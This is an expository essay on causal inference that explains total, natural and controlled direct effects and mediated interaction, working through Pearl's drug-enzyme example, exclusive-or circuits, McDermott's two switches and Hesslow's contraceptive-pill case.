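# Total and direct causal effects, and how one can exist without the other

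## Causal models, potential outcomes and kinds of effect

The total effect of one variable on another is the change in the second when someone changes the first and lets everything downstream respond. The direct effect is the change that remains when the variables in between are held fixed. Doctors, courts and social scientists regularly use this distinction, often without naming it. A drug may help a patient directly or by changing something in the blood, and an employer may reject an applicant because of her sex or because of qualifications that differ between the sexes.

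A cause can have a direct effect on an outcome but no total effect, for instance because a second route carries an influence of equal size and opposite sign. AI safety researchers are interested in such cases because they want to know what an AI system has reason to influence and by which route. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) builds on the same causal definitions to describe which parts of its surroundings a system benefits from changing.

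The definitions have to be formal because "holding everything else equal" can mean at least two different operations, which can give different answers for the same patient.

### A model with three variables

An example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl has three variables: a drug X, an enzyme M in the patient's blood, and recovery Y. Each is either present (1) or absent (0). The drug tends to raise the enzyme, the enzyme helps recovery, and the drug also acts on recovery by other means, so the causal graph has three arrows: X → M, M → Y and X → Y. The enzyme is a mediator, a variable that lies on a causal path from the cause to the outcome. *The Mediation Formula* (Pearl, 2011) gives the numbers used for this example further down.

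A structural causal model turns the drawing into equations. A fixed function computes each variable from its direct causes and from background factors that the model leaves out:

X = U_X

M = g(X, U_M)

Y = h(X, M, U_Y)

U_X stands for whatever leads this patient to take the drug, U_M for whatever else affects the enzyme (such as diet or genes), and U_Y for whatever else affects recovery. The functions g and h are the same for everybody, and patients differ only in their background factors. These three factors determine everything about the patient's behaviour in the model, which is why Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, calls the triple a "unit". A probability distribution over the triples describes the population.

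Omitting an arrow is a much stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow from X to Y allows a direct dependence of any size and sign. Without that arrow, X would not appear in h, and in every patient the drug could change recovery only through the enzyme.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. In the equations, this replaces the first line with X = x and leaves the other two unchanged. The usual reasons for taking the drug then no longer affect who takes it. This differs from observing the patients who happen to take the drug, who may be sicker or richer than the rest. Carey illustrates the difference with a lawn and a sprinkler that runs half the time. Among healthy lawns, 90 per cent have the sprinkler on. But if a gardener transplants healthy grass onto the lawn, the chance that the sprinkler is on stays at 50 per cent, because grass does not affect sprinklers.

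The potential outcome Y(x) is the value that Y would take for a given unit if an intervention set X to x. To find it, one solves the altered equations with that unit's background factors:

Y(x) = h(x, g(x, U_M), U_Y)

Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it, and nobody observes both. Similarly, M(x) is the enzyme level under X = x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome when an intervention sets the drug to x and the enzyme to m.

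Pearl's do-notation and the statistician Donald Rubin's potential outcomes describe the same operation, the first for a population and the second for a single unit. Y(x), which Pearl writes with x as a subscript, is one unit's outcome when X is set to x, and E[Y | do(X = x)] is the mean of Y(x) over all units. Carey treats the two frameworks as equivalent, with the practical difference that Pearl derives potential outcomes from equations and a graph, while Rubin starts from them.

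One more object completes the kit, and it is the strange one. A nested counterfactual, Y(x, M(x′)), is the value Y would take if X were x while M took the value it would have had under x′:

Y(x, M(x′)) = h(x, g(x′, U_M), U_Y)

The drug enters this expression twice, and its two values can differ. Y(1, M(0)), for example, is the patient's outcome with the drug in the body and the enzyme at the level it would have had without the drug. If the drug changes this patient's enzyme level, setting the drug alone cannot produce that combination. Carey calls such queries cross-world because they combine two incompatible interventions. When the two values agree, the expression reduces to an ordinary potential outcome, Y(x, M(x)) = Y(x). The derivation of the decomposition below uses little besides this identity.

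### Four effects

All four definitions concern the change from X = 0 to X = 1, and E stands for the average over the population. The total effect is

TE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The drug changes, the enzyme does whatever it does in response, and recovery reflects both. A randomised trial of the drug estimates exactly this.

The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at one chosen value m for everybody:

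CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

The controlled direct effect is defined separately for each value of m, and these effects can differ. A drug that works only when the enzyme is present has a controlled direct effect of zero at m = 0 and a positive one at m = 1. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) says that X has a direct effect on Y in a given unit if changing X changes Y for at least one setting of the other variables.

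The natural direct effect also stops the mediator from responding, but it leaves each patient's mediator where it was:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Someone whose enzyme would have been present without the drug keeps it, and someone whose enzyme would have been absent goes on without it. The natural indirect effect does the reverse. It withholds the drug and gives each patient the enzyme level that the drug would have produced:

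NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

In his 2001 paper, Pearl argues that the two kinds of direct effect serve different decisions. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin alters how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe or forbid aspirin alongside the drug needs the controlled direct effects, with aspirin and without. A manufacturer considering a new formula that doesn't cause headaches needs the natural direct effect, which is the drug's effect when patients still take aspirin for headaches with other causes, in amounts that vary from person to person. Setting everyone's headaches to zero would be the wrong calculation, because the new formula disables only the path from the drug to headaches, and headaches can still vary for other reasons.

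There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding the enzyme fixed blocks the route through it, but the direct arrow from drug to recovery has no variable on it that could be held fixed. A nested counterfactual avoids this problem by setting X = 0 in the recovery equation and X = 1 in the enzyme equation.

In linear models, the controlled and natural direct effects are equal. Let M = aX + U_M and Y = bX + cM + U_Y, where a, b and c are constants. Then, for a one-unit increase in X, the controlled direct effect is b at every level of M, the natural direct effect is also b, the natural indirect effect is ac, and the total effect is b + ac. The total effect is therefore the sum of the direct and indirect effects, a result that social scientists long took for granted.

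The definitions that replaced the linear ones came out of epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate an exposure's direct effect from the effect relayed by an intermediate variable. They called the direct effect "pure" when the intermediate stays at its unexposed level. They also showed that randomising the exposure is not enough to separate the two effects without special assumptions, a result that, according to Pearl, led researchers to neglect the quantities for nine years. Pearl had found no operational meaning in the indirect effect in his 2000 book, but in 2001 he adopted the definition and renamed it "natural", as Robins and Richardson (2010) record in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. Robins and Greenland's analysis already applied to non-linear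 models, as Pearl notes, so the usual account, that they defined the quantities and Pearl generalised them to non-linear models, is roughly right but a little unfair to them. Pearl connected the quantities to causal graphs, with definitions that work for any structural equations and extend to any chosen set of paths.

### One patient and the average patient

Each definition has a version for a single unit, without the expectation E. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he receives the treatment, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. His natural direct effect is zero, because the treatment does nothing if he takes no aspirin, as he would untreated. His controlled direct effect with aspirin is one. If we also assume, as Pearl does not state, that aspirin alone does not cure this patient, then his natural indirect effect is zero too. His total effect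 is still one, even though both natural effects are zero, because with the treatment he takes aspirin and recovers.

An average effect combines gains and losses across patients, so it can be zero when a treatment affects no one, or when large benefits to some patients cancel out large harms to all the others.

Carey uses two models to show how little averages can reveal about individual units. In the first, 90 per cent of lawns are healthy only if the sprinkler runs, and the other 10 per cent are healthy only if it does not. In the second, 80 per cent are healthy only if the sprinkler runs, 10 per cent are healthy regardless, and 10 per cent fail regardless. (Carey prints 90, 5 and 5 per cent for the second model, but the shares given here are the ones that match the first model's averages.) In both models, 90 per cent of lawns are healthy with every sprinkler on and 10 per cent with every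 sprinkler off, so the average effect is 0.80. But the sprinkler ruins a tenth of the lawns in the first model and none in the second. No experiment on the sprinkler could distinguish the two models, because an experimenter sees each lawn under only one setting.

If the shares in the first model were half and half (an invented figure), half the lawns would be healthy only with the sprinklers on and the rest only with them off. The average total effect would then be exactly zero, even though the sprinklers determine whether each lawn is healthy. A claim that X has "no total effect" on Y is therefore incomplete unless it is clear whether it concerns each unit or the mean. The same is true of claims about direct and indirect effects.

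### The drug and the enzyme in numbers

Pearl made up the following figures for the drug example and presents them as the result of a randomised trial.

| Drug (X) | Enzyme (M) | Share of patients who recover |
|---|---|---|
| yes | present | 0.80 |
| yes | absent | 0.40 |
| no | present | 0.30 |
| no | absent | 0.20 |

The enzyme is present in 75 per cent of the patients who receive the drug and in 40 per cent of those who do not. If no background factor influences both the enzyme and recovery, the four shares are the averages of Y(x, m), and the effects can be calculated from these figures.

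The controlled direct effects come straight from the table. Without the enzyme the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, and with it by 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The other three effects need averages in which the enzyme varies between patients:

E[Y(1)] = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70

E[Y(0)] = 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.24

E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.56

E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.275

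These are easier to follow in a square grid, with the drug's own action in the rows and the state of the enzyme in the columns.

| | Enzyme as it would be without the drug | Enzyme as it would be with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 0.24 | 0.275 |
| With the drug | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The total effect is the difference along the diagonal, 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46. The natural direct effect is the difference down the left-hand column, 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32. It is also the average of the two controlled direct effects, weighted by how common the enzyme is among untreated patients (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.50). The natural indirect effect is the difference along the top row, 0.275 − 0.24 = 0.035.

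Pearl's calculation of the total effect mistakenly has 0.10 where it should have 0.60. Taken literally, that line gives 0.56, but his stated result of 0.46 is correct. The same slip recurs in the 2014 paper, where he reuses the numbers for a training programme, the homework it encourages and the exam that follows.

### The missing 0.105

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.355. The total is 0.46, so 0.105 is unaccounted for.

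To see where it went, start with the total effect for one unit and use the fact that Y(x) = Y(x, M(x)):

Y(1) − Y(0) = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Add and subtract Y(1, M(0)), which splits the change into two steps:

[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))] + [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The first bracket is the natural direct effect. The second is the effect of letting the enzyme respond, but in a patient who already has the drug. The natural indirect effect, by contrast, is the effect of the same enzyme shift in a patient who does not have the drug. If the shift matters equally in both situations, the second bracket is simply the natural indirect effect and the sum works out. If not, there is a difference left over:

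MI = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))]

and so

TE = NDE + NIE + MI

The leftover term is the mediated interaction. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and this interaction is mediated because it contributes only to the extent that the drug changes the enzyme level. The identity follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for every unit and every average, whatever the functions g and h are.

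When the mediator is either present or absent, the term has a simpler form. For one unit it equals

[M(1) − M(0)] × [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)]

The first factor is the drug's effect on the enzyme. The second is the difference between the drug's effect on recovery with the enzyme and its effect without it. The product is zero if the drug does not affect the enzyme or if the enzyme does not change the drug's effect on recovery. If no background factor affects both the enzyme and recovery, we can average the two factors separately and multiply: (0.75 − 0.40) × (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.105.

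Pearl derives the same product from a regression equation with a term for drug times enzyme, and identifies it as the reason the sum fails. But he prefers to write the general identity without a third term, so that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from drug to no drug. In the square, the reverse indirect effect runs along the bottom row from right to left and equals 0.56 − 0.70 = −0.14. Subtracting it from the direct effect of 0.32 gives 0.46 again. The identity needs no separate interaction term because the 0.14 already combines the original indirect effect (0.035) with the interaction (0.105).

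Other authors define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, which here is 0.14, so that the two parts add up to the total. Pearl objects that the parts then no longer describe the same change, since one starts from untreated patients and the other from treated ones. The objection seems fair, and adding a separate interaction term resolves it while the parts still add up to the total effect.

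What the term means in practice depends on which path is cut. If a new version of the drug no longer raised the enzyme but otherwise worked as before, the recovery rate among treated patients would fall from 0.70 to 0.56, a loss of 30.4 per cent of the drug's benefit. If a substitute raised the enzyme and did nothing else, the rate would fall to 0.275, a loss of over 92 per cent. The two losses add up to more than the whole benefit because each includes the interaction, which needs both paths. Pearl concludes that the enzyme acts more like a catalyst for the drug than like a cure, and that a different stimulant of the enzyme would be a poor replacement. His 2011 text wrongly describes the 30.4 per cent as a share of the patients who recovered, but 24 patients in 100 recover without any drug. The 2014 paper correctly describes it as a share of the increase in recovery.

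The identity also implies that a direct effect can exist without a total effect only if the indirect effect and the interaction add up to the direct effect with its sign reversed. With Pearl's recovery rates, no effect of the drug on the enzyme could produce this cancellation. Even if the drug eliminated the enzyme in every patient, 40 per cent would recover with the drug, against 24 per cent without the drug. The direct effect would still be 0.32, the indirect effect −0.04 and the interaction −0.12, for a total of 0.16.

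## The exclusive-or circuit: a direct effect and no total effect

In Pearl's drug example, the direct effect was too large for any change in the enzyme to cancel, but in a circuit with a single logic gate the cancellation can be complete. The exclusive-or (XOR) gate has two inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
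| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two inputs interact as strongly as two binary variables can. Flipping either input always flips the output, but the direction depends on the other input. Raising the first input raises the output when the second is 0 and lowers it when the second is 1.

Suppose X is the first input and the second is either a copy of X or an independent coin flip. In both circuits, an experiment on X can show no effect on the output, though for different reasons.

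### The copy circuit

Let X be a switch, M a relay that copies the switch, and Y a lamp connected to the gate's output:

M = X

Y = X XOR M

The relay is the mediator. Turning on the switch also turns on the relay, so the gate always receives two equal inputs and the lamp stays off:

Y(0) = 0 XOR 0 = 0

Y(1) = 1 XOR 1 = 0

The total effect is zero. No background factor enters either equation, so this holds for every unit, and it makes no difference how often the switch is on. (An agent that chose X and was rewarded according to Y would have no reason to prefer either setting.)

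The controlled direct effects are as large as they can be. With the relay held at 0 the lamp follows the switch, and with the relay held at 1 it does the opposite:

CDE(0) = (1 XOR 0) − (0 XOR 0) = 1

CDE(1) = (1 XOR 1) − (0 XOR 1) = −1

For the natural effects we need the relay's own responses, M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1:

NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = (1 XOR 0) − (0 XOR 0) = 1

NIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = (0 XOR 1) − (0 XOR 0) = 1

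The direct and indirect effects add up to 2 and the total effect is 0, so the mediated interaction is −2. The product formula gives the same value. The switch changes the relay by 1, and the relay changes the switch's effect on the lamp from 1 to −1, so the product is 1 × (−2) = −2.

In the intact circuit, the switch has no total effect on the lamp, even though both natural effects are positive, because each natural effect describes the circuit with one of its wires cut. Pearl's 2001 paper similarly explains natural effects as the result of deactivating a path. If the relay sticks at 0, the lamp starts to follow the switch. If the switch's own lead to the gate breaks and that input stays at 0, the lamp follows the relay, which follows the switch.

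The direct effect is positive in both directions. If the switch starts at 1 and someone turns it off while the relay stays at 1, the lamp comes on. In a linear model, reversing the change would reverse the sign of the effect. Here the lamp is on exactly when the switch and relay differ. A natural direct effect of +1 therefore doesn't mean that the lamp is on more often when the switch is on.

### The coin circuit

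Now replace the relay with a coin C that shows 1 with probability p and has no connection to X:

Y = X XOR C

For a unit whose coin shows 0, Y equals X, so the total effect is +1. For a unit whose coin shows 1, Y is the opposite of X and the total effect is −1. Both cases fit in one expression:

Y(1) − Y(0) = (1 − C) − C = 1 − 2C

This is never zero. Its average over the population is 1 − 2p, which is zero only when p = 1/2. The units are then split evenly between two opposite responses, like the lawns in the sprinkler example.

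The coin isn't a mediator, because X has no effect on it. With no indirect path, the natural direct effect equals the total effect, which is 1 − 2C for a unit and 1 − 2p on average. At p = 1/2, both averages are zero. Only the effect with the coin held fixed remains, and it is +1 at C = 0 and −1 at C = 1. This counts as a controlled direct effect because the variables held fixed need not be mediators.

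| | Copy circuit | Coin circuit, p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect, one unit | 0 | +1 or −1 |
| Total effect, average | 0 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect, one unit | 1 | +1 or −1 |
| Natural direct effect, average | 1 | 0 |
| Natural indirect effect | 1 | 0 |
| Direct effect with the other input held at 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Direct effect with the other input held at 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the copy circuit, both kinds of direct effect are nonzero on average, and no unit has a total effect. In the coin circuit, only the controlled direct effect is nonzero on average, so the population has a direct effect without a total effect, but no individual unit does.

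The coin circuit's zero is also less robust than the copy circuit's. It requires the coin to show 1 with probability exactly 0.5, while the copy circuit's zero follows from the wiring. A small deviation from 0.5 can be hard to detect. If the probability were 0.49, the average effect would be 0.02, and a trial would need about 5,000 units in each arm before that difference reached twice its standard error.

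### When a direct effect can exist without a total effect

For a single unit, a natural direct effect exists without a total effect when two conditions hold:

Y(1, M(0)) ≠ Y(0, M(0))

Y(1, M(1)) = Y(0, M(0))

The first condition means that X changes Y if the mediator stays where it was. The second means that Y returns to its old value once the mediator responds. They can't both hold if M(1) = M(0), because their left-hand sides would then be equal. So X must affect the mediator, and the mediator must affect Y while X is at its new value. Within a single unit, therefore, only a mediated path can cancel a natural direct effect.

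Gates other than exclusive-or can also produce a direct effect and no total effect. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. Suppose the hiker ducks if and only if the boulder falls, and survives if there is no boulder or he ducks. He survives either way, so the boulder has no total effect on his survival. If he had stayed upright, as he would have without a boulder, it would have killed him, so the natural direct effect is −1. The natural indirect effect is zero, because ducking when there is no boulder doesn't change whether he survives. The mediated interaction is therefore +1, which by itself cancels the direct effect.

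A controlled direct effect can exist without a total effect under weaker conditions. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* repeats James Woodward's example of a car with a dead battery. Filling the tank doesn't help this car start, and there is no second path that compensates. Filling the tank still has a controlled direct effect on whether the car starts, because it would help if the battery were charged.

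Averages add one more possibility, the one in the coin circuit, where effects of opposite sign in different units cancel.

The converse, a total effect without a direct effect, is common. If X turns on a relay and the relay alone lights the lamp, X has a total effect of 1 and no direct effect. But it can't happen without a mediated path, and the proof is short. Let M stand for all the other direct causes of Y. If X has no direct effect in a given unit, then Y(1, m) = Y(0, m) for every m, and the total effect becomes

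Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

If this is not zero, M(1) must differ from M(0). X then changes M and M changes Y, which is a mediated path.

The proof holds for individual units but not for averages. Let U be a fair coin, let M = U, and let Y = X XOR M XOR U. When no one intervenes on M, M and U are equal and cancel, so Y = X and the total effect is 1. No path runs from X to M. Setting M to either value breaks its link to U, so the two match in only half the units. Y equals X in those units and the opposite of X in the rest, so both average controlled direct effects are zero, even though X still affects Y in every unit.

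### What a trial of X alone misses

If an experimenter randomises X in the copy circuit and records Y, Y is 0 in every unit of both arms. The switch and the lamp therefore appear to be unconnected.

Recording the relay as well doesn't reveal the direct effect. M always equals X, so the data contain no case where they differ, and no statistical method can determine what the lamp would do in such a case without further assumptions. The experimenter has to set the relay too. With M held at 0, the lamp turns on and off with the switch.

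If the experimenter sets the relay in this second experiment by independent tosses of a fair coin, the copy circuit becomes the coin circuit with p = 1/2. The difference in the average of Y between the two values of X is then zero again. The effect appears only when the experimenter compares units with the same relay setting.

An unreliable relay would make the direct effect easier to detect. Suppose the relay copies wrongly in 10 per cent of units (an invented rate), whichever way the switch is set. The lamp then lights in exactly those units. X still has no total effect in any of them, because the lamp lights at both settings. But X and M now sometimes differ by accident, which never happens with a reliable relay. If nothing else affects both the copying errors and the lamp, recording M is enough to reveal the direct effect.

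In a trial of X on the coin circuit with p = 1/2, Y = 1 in half of each arm. An experimenter can reveal the effect of X by setting the coin, or by recording it and splitting the results by its value, because the coin varies independently of X. Changing the coin's bias also reveals an effect. At p = 0.4, for example, the average total effect is 0.2. If each unit keeps its coin between trials, the experimenter can also test the same unit with both values of X and see Y flip. In the same test on the copy circuit, Y would not change.

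Programs that infer causal graphs from data usually assume faithfulness, meaning that variables connected in the graph are also statistically dependent. This assumption rules out both circuits in advance.

### McDermott's two switches

Philosophers know the copy circuit, with its output inverted, from a case that Michael McDermott published in 1995. *Why so? or Why no?* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2009), a paper on explaining the results of database queries, retells it. Two players, A and B, each have a switch, and a third person receives a shock if both switches are in the same position. A wants to prevent the shock and sees B's switch on the left, so he moves his own to the right. B wants the shock, so when she sees this she moves her switch to the right too, and the third person receives the shock.

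B copies A, and the shock equals 1 − (A XOR B), so the shock is always 1. This reverses all the signs from the copy circuit. A's move has a direct effect of −1 on the shock, an indirect effect of −1 and a total effect of zero.

McDermott's case is an argument against the transitivity of causation, the principle that if a causes b and b causes c, then a causes c. A's move caused B's move, and B's move caused the shock. If causation is transitive, A's attempt to prevent the shock was one of its causes, which most people find hard to accept. Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock observe in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) that even philosophers who reject transitivity in general accept it for simple chains in which the last event depends on the first. McDermott's case is not such a chain, because the shock doesn't depend on A's move.

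David Lewis, in *Causation as Influence*, accepts the unwelcome conclusion. He compares the case with others in which one side makes a move, the other side counters it, and the counter wins. The first move decides which of two routes leads to the defeat, and Lewis considers that enough to make it a cause. He admits some ambivalence but thinks the contrary intuition comes from mistakes. The first move often delays the defeat, and people assume that what hinders an outcome can't also cause it. Such moves usually help the side that makes them, and people confuse what usually happens with what happened this time. People also notice that the outcome would have been the same without the move. Lewis replies that if one assassin shoots while another stands ready, the victim would have died anyway, but the first assassin still caused the death.

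In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl object that Lewis makes an unjustified leap in this argument, from the claim that A's move caused the shock to come about in one way rather than another to the claim that it caused the shock. The objection seems right. If a detour makes a train arrive from the north instead of the south, the detour explains which way the train came but not why it arrived.

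Under their own definition, however, A's move is a cause, as Lewis held. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome depends on it under some permitted setting of the other variables, and with B's switch held on the right, the shock depends on A's switch. Meliou and colleagues object that this definition finds a cause for something that is always true. Under their alternative, only the inputs of a system can be causes or be held fixed. A's move is then not a cause, but in the two-equation model neither is B's, since the equations compute B from A.

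Hitchcock rejects transitivity and tests each route separately. A route from cause to effect is active if the effect depends on the cause while the variables on other routes keep their actual values. The test works well for the hiker. Given that he ducked, his survival didn't depend on the boulder, so the boulder didn't cause it. The test also handles another of McDermott's examples, in which a dog bites a terrorist's right hand and he sets off his bomb with the left. The bite changed which hand he used, but the explosion depended only on whether he pushed the button, so the bite had neither a direct nor an indirect effect on the explosion. With the two switches, however, the direct route is active, because with B's switch on the right, moving A's back to the left would have prevented the shock. Someone who rejects transitivity may therefore still have to call A's move a cause.

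Fischer (2021), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, thinks the trouble comes from looking for a single concept of cause. He discusses a version with a light bulb in place of the shock. B's choice is a "total" cause of the light, because changing it alone would have left the bulb off. A's choice is a "path-changing" cause. Changing it alone would only have sent the current through the other wire, and the bulb would have stayed off only if someone had also stopped B from responding. This is the distinction between total and direct effects applied to a single event. I think Fischer is right that it matters most to somebody who wants to intervene, since that person needs to know whether one change is enough or a second is also required.

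### Eberhardt's hidden cause

The coin circuit also raises the question of whether X is a cause of Y at all if no experiment on the observed variables could show it. Under Woodward's definition, x is a direct cause of z, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on x changes z or its probability while interventions hold the other variables in the set fixed. In the coin circuit with p = 1/2, X is a direct cause of Y relative to {X, C, Y} but not relative to {X, Y}.

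Eberhardt gives a noisy version in which the output is 1 with probability 0.8 when exactly one input is 1 and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The average effect is then 0.6 × (1 − 2p), so again it is hidden only at p = 1/2. His main example is more resilient. It has three observed variables, with arrows x → y, y → z and x → z, and two unobserved ones. The unobserved u affects x and z, and the unobserved v affects y and z. The direct arrow from x to z matters only when u = 1 and y = 1, and the probability that z = 1 is then as follows:

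| | v = 1 (40 per cent of units) | v = 0 (60 per cent of units) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| x = 1 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Changing x lowers the probability by 0.15 in 40 per cent of units and raises it by 0.10 in the other 60 per cent, so the average change is −0.06 + 0.06 = 0. Eberhardt compares this model with one that has no direct arrow, where all four entries are 0.80. The two models give identical distributions of x, y and z when nobody intervenes and when an experimenter randomises any one or two of the three. He also gives a version in which the equation for z is deterministic. In that version, when u = 1 and y = 1, z equals 1 if and only if x equals v, where v is a fair coin. This is the coin circuit with its output inverted, placed inside a larger graph, and the undetected effect is as large as an effect on a binary variable can be.

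All these experiments use ordinary do-interventions, also called hard interventions. A soft intervention leaves the usual causes in place and changes only how the variable responds to them. Giving every participant in a study an extra 5,000 dollars is a soft intervention on income, because education and the other usual causes still affect it.

A soft intervention on y can reveal the hidden arrow. In the original model, when x = 1, y is 1 with probability 0.8 whatever the value of v, so the usual 40 per cent of units with x = 1 and y = 1 have v = 1. If an experimenter raises that probability to 0.85 only for units with v = 1, their share of this group rises slightly, and the negative effect outweighs the positive one. The share of all units with x = y = z = 1 is then 24.856 per cent with the arrow and 24.928 per cent without it. The difference is tiny, but a larger increase in the probability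 would make it larger. A hard intervention on y can't reveal the arrow, because it cuts the link between v and y that the method relies on.

This is awkward for Woodward's definition, which doesn't mention soft interventions and would have the experimenter intervene on x while fixing y. Eberhardt considers several replies. One is to apply the definition only where there are no unobserved common causes. But once the experimenter has set both x and y, u and v affect only z, so they are no different from the background noise that Woodward allows. This restriction would also exclude much of science. Another reply is to assume faithfulness, which would exclude the example because the effects cancel only at exact values. But that assumption would also exclude many deterministic systems that experiments can handle well.

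A more natural reply is to accept that if no hard intervention on the observed variables makes a difference, x is not a direct cause of z relative to those variables. This fits Woodward's practical view of causation, but he must then deny an effect that someone else can demonstrate with a soft intervention.

The definition could instead allow soft interventions, but Eberhardt thinks the account would then lose much of its practical appeal. An experimenter can randomise a treatment without knowing what normally causes it, but needs to know a good deal about v to change how y responds to it. It is also unclear what counts as the same soft intervention in two models with different equations. Eberhardt concludes that Woodward's definition is consistent but incomplete, and that its defenders have to say which extra assumptions they accept.

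Pearl's definition of a direct effect avoids the problem because it allows any setting of the other variables in the model, including u and v. With u, v and y all fixed at 1, changing x lowers the probability of z from 0.80 to 0.65, so x is a direct cause of z whether or not anyone can observe u and v. The drawback is that two researchers can disagree about the arrow from x to z while agreeing on the result of every hard intervention they can make.

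## The contraceptive pill: opposing paths that cancel, and how to estimate them

The exclusive-or circuits hide a direct effect because their two inputs interact. Two paths can also cancel without any interaction, when one raises the outcome by exactly as much as the other lowers it. The standard example comes from a short 1976 note in which Germund Hesslow argued against the view that causes always raise the probability of their effects. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis (clotting in a blood vessel), but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. Hesslow didn't know the actual risks, but he thought that where women had no other contraceptives, those on the pill would probably have fewer clots overall.

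Both influences are real. Relias Media, a medical trade publisher, describes two studies of British primary-care records in which most of the newer combined pills carried a higher risk of clots than second-generation pills. The researchers noted that the risk was still lower than during pregnancy.

### Two paths of equal size

The following figures are invented. Suppose that the number of women per 1,000 who develop a clot in a given year is

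risk = 1 + 2X + 8M

where X is 1 for women on the pill and M is 1 for women who become pregnant. Without the pill 30 per cent become pregnant, and with it 5 per cent. The two groups then have the same risk:

Without the pill: 1 + 8 × 0.30 = 3.4

With the pill: 1 + 2 + 8 × 0.05 = 3.4

The total effect is zero. To find the natural effects, we also need the two mixed cases, in which women take the pill but become pregnant at the rate expected without it, or don't take it but become pregnant at the rate expected with it.

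| | 30 per cent pregnant, as without the pill | 5 per cent pregnant, as with the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Without the pill | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| With the pill | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The natural direct effect is 5.4 − 3.4 = +2 and the natural indirect effect is 1.4 − 3.4 = −2, so the two cancel. The pill adds 2 whether or not a woman is pregnant, so the interaction is zero. In the copy circuit, both natural effects were +1 and an interaction of −2 cancelled them. Taking women off the pill reverses the signs of both effects.

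The total effect is zero only for some groups of women. It equals 2 minus 8 times the fall in the pregnancy rate, so it is zero only if the rate falls by 25 percentage points. Among women who would otherwise use another reliable method, the rate might fall by only 5 points, and the pill would then raise the risk by 1.6 per 1,000. If 40 per cent would otherwise become pregnant, the pill would lower the risk by 0.8 per 1,000. A trial that found no effect in one population would therefore be little guide to the effect in another.

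The total effect isn't always the relevant quantity, either. Consider a woman choosing between the pill and a copper coil, and assume that the coil prevents pregnancy equally well and doesn't affect clotting. Her risk of a clot would be 3.4 per 1,000 with the pill and 1.4 with the coil. The difference, 2 per 1,000, is the pill's direct effect. Preventing pregnancy doesn't reduce this difference, because the coil does so equally well.

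The total effect of zero is also only an average. If the pill never causes a pregnancy, 5 per cent of the women become pregnant with or without it, 25 per cent become pregnant only without it, and 70 per cent do not become pregnant either way. For the 25 per cent whose pregnancies the pill prevents, it adds 2 to the risk and removes 8, so their risk falls by 6. For everyone else, the risk rises by 2. The average is 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 2 = 0, although the pill changes every woman's risk.

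### Does the pill cause thrombosis?

Philosophers who define causes in terms of probability had trouble with this example. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, proposed that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every group of cases that are alike in all other causes of the effect. This condition handles cases such as smoking and exercise. If smokers exercise more than other people, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it, smokers may have no more heart disease than anyone else. We see the harm when we compare smokers and non-smokers who exercise equally.

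Pregnancy differs from exercise in this example because the pill changes the pregnancy rate. Cartwright did not want to hold fixed anything that the cause brings about, since that would distort the probabilities. But she admitted that this rule excluded too much, because the same factor can occur for other reasons, and many women avoid pregnancy without the pill.

Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* follows the long debate that Cartwright later had with Ellery Eells over such cases. Eells would never hold a mediator fixed. If you phone a friend who has no caller ID, your call makes no difference to whether she answers given that her phone is ringing, but it would be absurd to deny that your call made her answer. Eells therefore denied that the pill could be relevant to thrombosis in two ways in any one population. He also rejected averaging over different kinds of women, calling such an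 average "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". Cartwright replied that we should hold pregnancy fixed for the women whom the pill did not keep from becoming pregnant. In the invented figures, these are the 75 per cent whose risk rises by 2.

Weinberger thinks the debate went wrong by treating a question about paths as a question about populations, and the figures support this view. Among the 25 per cent whom the pill protects from pregnancy, the fall of 6 is the sum of +2 through the blood and −8 through pregnancy. Both effects occur in each of these women, so dividing the population cannot separate them. Weinberger instead builds on Pearl's natural effects and defines the effect along each path as the amount the outcome would change if a change in the cause travelled along that path only.

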